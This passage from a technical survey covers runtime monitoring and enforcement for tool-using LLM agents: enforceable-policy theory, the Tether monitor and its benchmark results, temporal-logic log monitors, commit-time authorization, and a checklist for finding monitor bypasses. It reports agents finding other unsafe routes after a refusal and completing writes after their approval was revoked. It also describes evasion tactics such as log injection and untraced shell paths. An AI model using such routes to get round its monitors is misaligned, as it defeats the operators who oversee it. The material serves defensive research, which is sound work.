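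## Enforcing and monitoring the invariants while the agent runs

Proofs and tests describe a runtime as it was when somebody checked it. Later, a user may edit a permission file, the language model may write a definition file for a new child agent, or a plugin update may add a tool that nobody has analysed. Other effects were never included in the formal model, such as the usage data that `read_page` sends to a server. The earlier results are still true, but they don't cover everything the agent can do.

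Runtime verification checks the events of a run against a formal property. A monitor can detect violations from a finished log, but to prevent them it must check each action before it takes effect. In the research that Dantas and colleagues surveyed, runtime monitoring was the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, although its guarantees covered only single steps or short sequences.

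### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor watches one run and knows only what has happened so far. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies it can enforce if its only power is to stop the run:

1. The monitor sees a single run, so the policy must be a condition on single runs.
2. It cannot count on future steps. Once the run violates the policy, the monitor must stop it, even if a later step would have put things right, because the run might end before that step.
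3. It has to act after finitely many steps, so every violation must show up in some finite part of the run.

Together these conditions define the safety properties, so such a monitor can enforce safety properties and no others. Both permission invariants are safety properties. Noninterference fails the first condition, so a monitor can only enforce a stricter policy, such as blocking all network access once the trust bit is 0. Agent runtimes usually refuse a call and let the agent continue, but Schneider sees no material difference between stopping and replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one. Monitors that can also insert actions can enforce some properties beyond safety.

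A monitor can't enforce every safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock or an administrator's change to permissions. A monitor can enforce "no login within three time units of a failure" by blocking the login, but it can't enforce "every request gets a delivery within three time units", because the violation happens when the clock ticks, which the monitor can't block.

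Revocation raises the same problem. Suppose a user takes the net permission away from a parent while its child still has it. If the first invariant must hold at all times, it fails at that moment, and the monitor can't refuse the user's decision. An engineer can avoid this by restating the invariant as "no agent makes a call that needs a permission it or any of its ancestors lacks". Then only a call can violate the invariant, and the monitor can refuse calls. Similarly, "every revocation takes effect within d steps" becomes "no call uses a permission revoked more than d steps ago".

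### A state machine for each invariant

Schneider gives the example of a machine with two states that forbids sending messages after reading a file. With small changes, it becomes a monitor for the second invariant:

| State | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Untrusted content arrives | Switch to exposed, then deliver the content |
| Trusted | Anything else | Allow |
| Exposed | The agent calls a restricted tool | Refuse |
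| Exposed | Some code tries to restore trust but keeps the content | Refuse |
| Exposed | The runtime starts a fresh context | Switch to trusted |
| Exposed | Anything else | Allow |

The monitor for the first invariant has to store more state, namely the set P[a] of permissions granted to each running agent a. It uses these sets to compute live(a), which is P[a] for the root agent and P[a] ∩ live(parent of a) for any other agent.

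| Event | Can the monitor refuse it? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Agent a starts child c with permissions S | Yes | Allow if S ⊆ live(a), and set P[c] to S |
| Agent a makes a call that needs r | Yes | Allow if r is in live(a) |
| The user revokes r from a | No | Remove r from P[a] |
| The user grants r to a | No | Add r to P[a] |
| Agent a finishes | No | Remove a and all its descendants |

Because each call recomputes the intersection, a child that loses `net` when the user revokes it from the parent gets it back if the user later restores it to the parent. A cascading revocation would prevent this. A user's grant to a child has no effect while the parent lacks the permission. A product that allows such exceptions needs to store them separately.

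The two monitors can run side by side. Schneider points out that several monitors used together enforce all of their policies, so an engineer can write and check each one separately.

### Tether

Both state machines depend on predicting what an action will do, but a shell command arrives as text. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a sensitive inventory file. An agent uploads a harmless report, copies the inventory over the report, and then runs the same upload command again, which leaks the inventory.

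Tether, which comes mainly from Google DeepMind, runs each command before deciding whether to accept its effects:

1. It executes the command on a disposable layer over the filesystem. A tracer records the system calls, and a local proxy holds back each network request.
2. A component called Isolate translates the recording into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as `read`, `copy` and `uploadNet`.
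3. A monitor written in Lean checks each action against the policy and updates the labels on files and on the agent.
4. If the policy allows every action, Tether applies the file changes. Otherwise it discards them. It forwards a network request once the policy has allowed everything up to that point.

Labels in the published policy have a confidentiality part, from public to secret, and an integrity part, trusted or untrusted. A simple rule against leaks looks like this:

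```
rule no_leak : on uploadNet(file, host)
  if σ[file, content].C ⊑ Public ∨ host ∈ Approved
  then allow else deny "leak"
```

Here σ looks up a label, and C picks out its confidentiality part. When the agent copies the inventory over the report, the report takes on the inventory's label, so the rule blocks the second upload. The rule would still block the upload after a chain of ten copies. Sistla and colleagues compare this with Dogwood, an AWS monitor that checks rules against a log of past events. Dogwood needs a separate rule for each length of chain to catch such chains without also blocking harmless uploads.

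Proofs checked in Lean show that, for any policy in the language, adding permissive rules cannot undo a denial, nothing can override a policy marked as required, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a denied action leaves all labels unchanged. For the 24-rule policy in the experiments, they show that seven invariants hold over action sequences of any length. One is that an agent that has seen untrusted or sensitive data can no longer gain administrator privileges. A language model helped write the proofs.

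None of the eleven actions lowers the agent's own label, so its trust can only fall, as the second invariant requires. But the labels have to be right at the start. The published policy treats anything that no labelling rule matches as public and trusted, so a page from an unlisted website would leave the agent fully trusted, even though the proofs would still hold.

### Testing the part that Lean doesn't cover

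Isolate is ordinary, unverified code. It can't track how a program uses data internally, so it records flows conservatively. If a script reads `a.txt` and later writes `b.txt`, Isolate records a flow from one to the other, even if the script wrote something unrelated.

A missed flow would be more serious, because it would leave a file with too low a label. To look for such errors, Sistla and colleagues built a fuzzer that generates a random plan of file operations, then translates it both directly into abstract actions and into a shell script that runs in Isolate. The script uses a randomly chosen mechanism for each step, such as `cp`, a chain of pipes or a direct transfer inside the kernel. The monitor should reach the same decision and the same labels for both versions.

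They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get past the monitor on ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions, as they fixed gaps such as missing support for hard links. The result is encouraging, but the test counted only actions that the same model had judged to be within the system's scope.

For the main evaluation, they replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of coding agents, and compared Tether with the `auto` mode classifier from Claude Code:

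| Benchmark | Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | `auto` mode | 173 of 199 | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| MonitoringBenchHonest | `auto` mode, given Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| LinuxArena | `auto` mode | 142 of 145 | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
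| LinuxArena | `auto` mode, given Tether's policy | 143 of 145 | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

The perfect detection rate applies only to runs in which Isolate can trace every action. It excludes runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can only block entirely, and attacks that depend on meaning, such as malicious code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. The researchers counted 28.2% of runs in the first benchmark and 22.1% in the second as needing a monitor that can interpret content.

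The figures are probably also optimistic for new tasks, because the team refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs. In practice, false alarms would outnumber blocked attacks. If one run in 1,000 is an attack, a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, the average over both benchmarks, means about 47 harmless runs are blocked for each blocked attack. Some false alarms are hard to avoid. For example, `grep -r` opens every file in a folder, so Tether assumes that the agent has read any secret files there.

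Sistla and colleagues report that strace, their tracing tool, slowed the experiments, but they give no figure for the overhead. They suggest faster tracing inside the kernel. They leave support for child agents to future work, so their results provide no evidence about the first invariant.

### What the log has to contain

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tests monitors on existing logs, using recorded AgentDojo runs and STAC, a collection of 483 attacks made up of tool calls that mostly look harmless individually. The monitors check rules written in metric first-order temporal logic, which can express conditions on earlier events, particular objects and elapsed time. Each of the five general rules requires earlier approval for one kind of risky action: deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out,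 or changing settings or devices.

| Recorded runs | Runs in which at least one rule fired |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

The choice of monitor made no difference. On STAC, the widely used monitor MonPoly, its formally verified version VeriMon, and DejaVu, which uses a different algorithm, each flagged 347 attacks.

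The translation from tool calls to events caused more trouble. One of the keywords for recognising approvals was `ack`, which also matches tool names that contain "slack", so inviting a user to Slack counted as an approval and silenced every later alarm in that run. Fixing this and a related mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

The false alarm rate is high because an AgentDojo user gives one instruction at the start and sends no further messages, so the logs contain no approvals. The rule "no transfer without an earlier approval" therefore fires on every transfer, as a list of forbidden tool names would. In the banking tasks, the rules fired in 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

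Logging more context made a better rule possible. A rule that flagged a transfer only if the payee was missing from earlier account data fired in 24.0% of harmless banking runs, compared with 44.0% for the general rule about money, though the detection rate fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. But attackers can also write to the log. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that made the attacker look like a known payee, the rule stopped firing in 94.0% of the runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by trusting a payee only if it appeared in the reply to a lookup the agent had made. The planted line then never worked, and the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup tool could still defeat the rule.

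Some rules can't be checked on these logs because neither benchmark records times. Suppose an agent may export data only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. A run that exports the data 12 hours after consent follows the rule, while one that exports it 48 hours after consent breaks it. Both runs leave the same log, a consent followed by an export, so they can't be distinguished in any specification language.

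Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event record twelve fields: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval, session, state before, state after, and trust domain. These fields would be enough to check the consent rule, but not necessarily the first permission invariant. They identify the agent that acted but not its parent, and they show permissions only if someone includes them in the two state fields. A log used to check attenuation must also record each agent's parent and every grant and revocation.

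### When approval ends before the action takes effect

A monitor's decision can be correct when it is made but outdated by the time the agent acts. Suppose an agent prepares a software release, and the owner then withdraws the only approval for it. The files haven't changed, so a check of their version passes and the release goes out. The same kind of race can occur between checking a child's permissions and starting it, but here the approval and the files may belong to different services.

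Santos-Grueiro (2026, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*) found 17 public advisories about flaws of this general kind in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code, which have since been fixed. In five, something changed after the approval. For instance, a user approved a script, but the script was rewritten before the runtime ran it. In the other twelve, the approval had never covered what the runtime did, for example when the prompt left out some of a command's arguments.

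His remedy is commit-time authorization. At the moment an effect becomes permanent, at least one justification must meet all of these conditions:

- Its approval is still valid and names this exact effect.
- The facts that the approval relied on, such as a file's version, are still true.
- Every step that had to come first has finished.
- The request matches the approved effect in its target, operation and content.
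- Nobody has cancelled the branch of work that the request came from.

The conditions have to hold for the same justification. Suppose a support ticket is now at version 8, and the agent has two approvals for changing it:

| | Still valid? | Given for version 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, for version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No, the owner revoked it | Yes |

If a runtime checks separately whether some approval is valid and whether some approval matches the current version, both checks can pass even though no valid approval covers the change. Zhang and Zhang rule out a similar mistake by requiring that a single grant justify each action, and Santos-Grueiro extends this requirement to facts that come from several services.

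The service that makes the change must check the justification and write the change in one atomic step. If another service manages approvals, it can issue a single-use, short-lived reservation for the exact effect. If the owner then revokes the approval, the reservation still works until it is used or expires. Revocation can therefore take up to τ + 2ε to take effect, where τ is the reservation's lifetime and each clock is within ε of the true time. This design satisfies the version of the invariant that allows a delay.

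The Lean model covers the selection of a complete justification, sequences of atomic writes, and reservations. The proofs show that every write in a run had a complete justification when it happened, and that a reservation works only once and only for its own effect. They assume that every effect goes through the protected service, that the policy lists every relevant fact, and that the services issue honest records. They don't cover the Python implementation, crash recovery, or policy changes.

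In tests with LangChain, a popular agent framework, Santos-Grueiro changed the state of a ticket or its approval just before the agent's write. The unmodified framework carried out all 28 such writes, and the protected version refused all 28. That result follows from the design, since the protected service applies the same rule that defines an unauthorised write. It's more informative to see how often agents notice a change without protection. This table shows how many of 36 runs ended with the task completed through an unauthorised write:

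| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12, which probably explains much of the difference in the last column. A notice works well if it arrives in time, but an owner can revoke an approval after the agent last checks it, so the service still has to check the approval too.

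The check adds less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds. Contention is a bigger problem. When 16 workers tried to change the same object at once, one succeeded and the other 15 had to start again, because the first write changed the object's version and their approvals were valid only for the old one.

### Finding paths around the monitor

What an agent does after a refusal depends on what else it can reach. In Santos-Grueiro's coding tasks, the instructions named a test site with its own approval, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 released their work there in 11 of 12 runs after losing permission for the live site. Dantas and colleagues describe a less fortunate study of customer-service agents. A monitor blocked 94% of their unsafe actions, but they found other unsafe routes. In most settings, under 5% of tasks ended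 with a correct result and no safety violation. Some routes may bypass the monitor altogether, so an operator should look for them before an agent does:

1. **List effects before tools.** Write down the effects that matter, such as sending data, writing outside the workspace, starting processes, spending money and changing permission files. For each effect, list every component that could cause it, including shells, interpreters, plugins, MCP servers, hooks, background jobs, child agents and restored sessions.
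2. **Record effects independently.** Use a disposable machine with dummy files and accounts. Record what happens with the operating system's tracing, a network proxy and the audit logs of connected services, rather than the runtime's own log.
3. **Refuse everything.** Set the monitor to deny every action, then try a harmless action through each component. Apart from the runtime's own housekeeping, any effect that still occurs has bypassed the monitor.
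4. **Match effects to decisions.** Restore the normal policy and repeat the actions. An effect without a matching decision is unmediated. If the decision describes a different effect, the translation into events is wrong.
5. **Remove inherited credentials.** Check which environment variables, login files, key agents and cloud identities a child process can use. Start the runtime without them and supply only what the task needs. Then revoke those credentials during a run and see what still works.
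6. **Close or block each path.** If neither is possible, add the component to the trusted base and reduce its access.

Shells need particular care because a monitor may cover only some of the programs they start. According to Sistla and colleagues, the shell in AWS's Strands Box sandbox records file events for the commands it implements itself, but not for a permitted program such as `tar`. Tether has similar gaps in its monitoring, including shared memory and the Linux interface io_uring, which can move data without the usual system calls. It blocks access to both.

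The operator should also confirm that each plugin's installed code matches the code somebody approved. In one of the Claude Code advisories, a user had approved a plugin at a fixed version, but the program installed the latest code from a branch with the same name. A new plugin, tool, credential or runtime version is therefore a reason to repeat steps 3 to 5.
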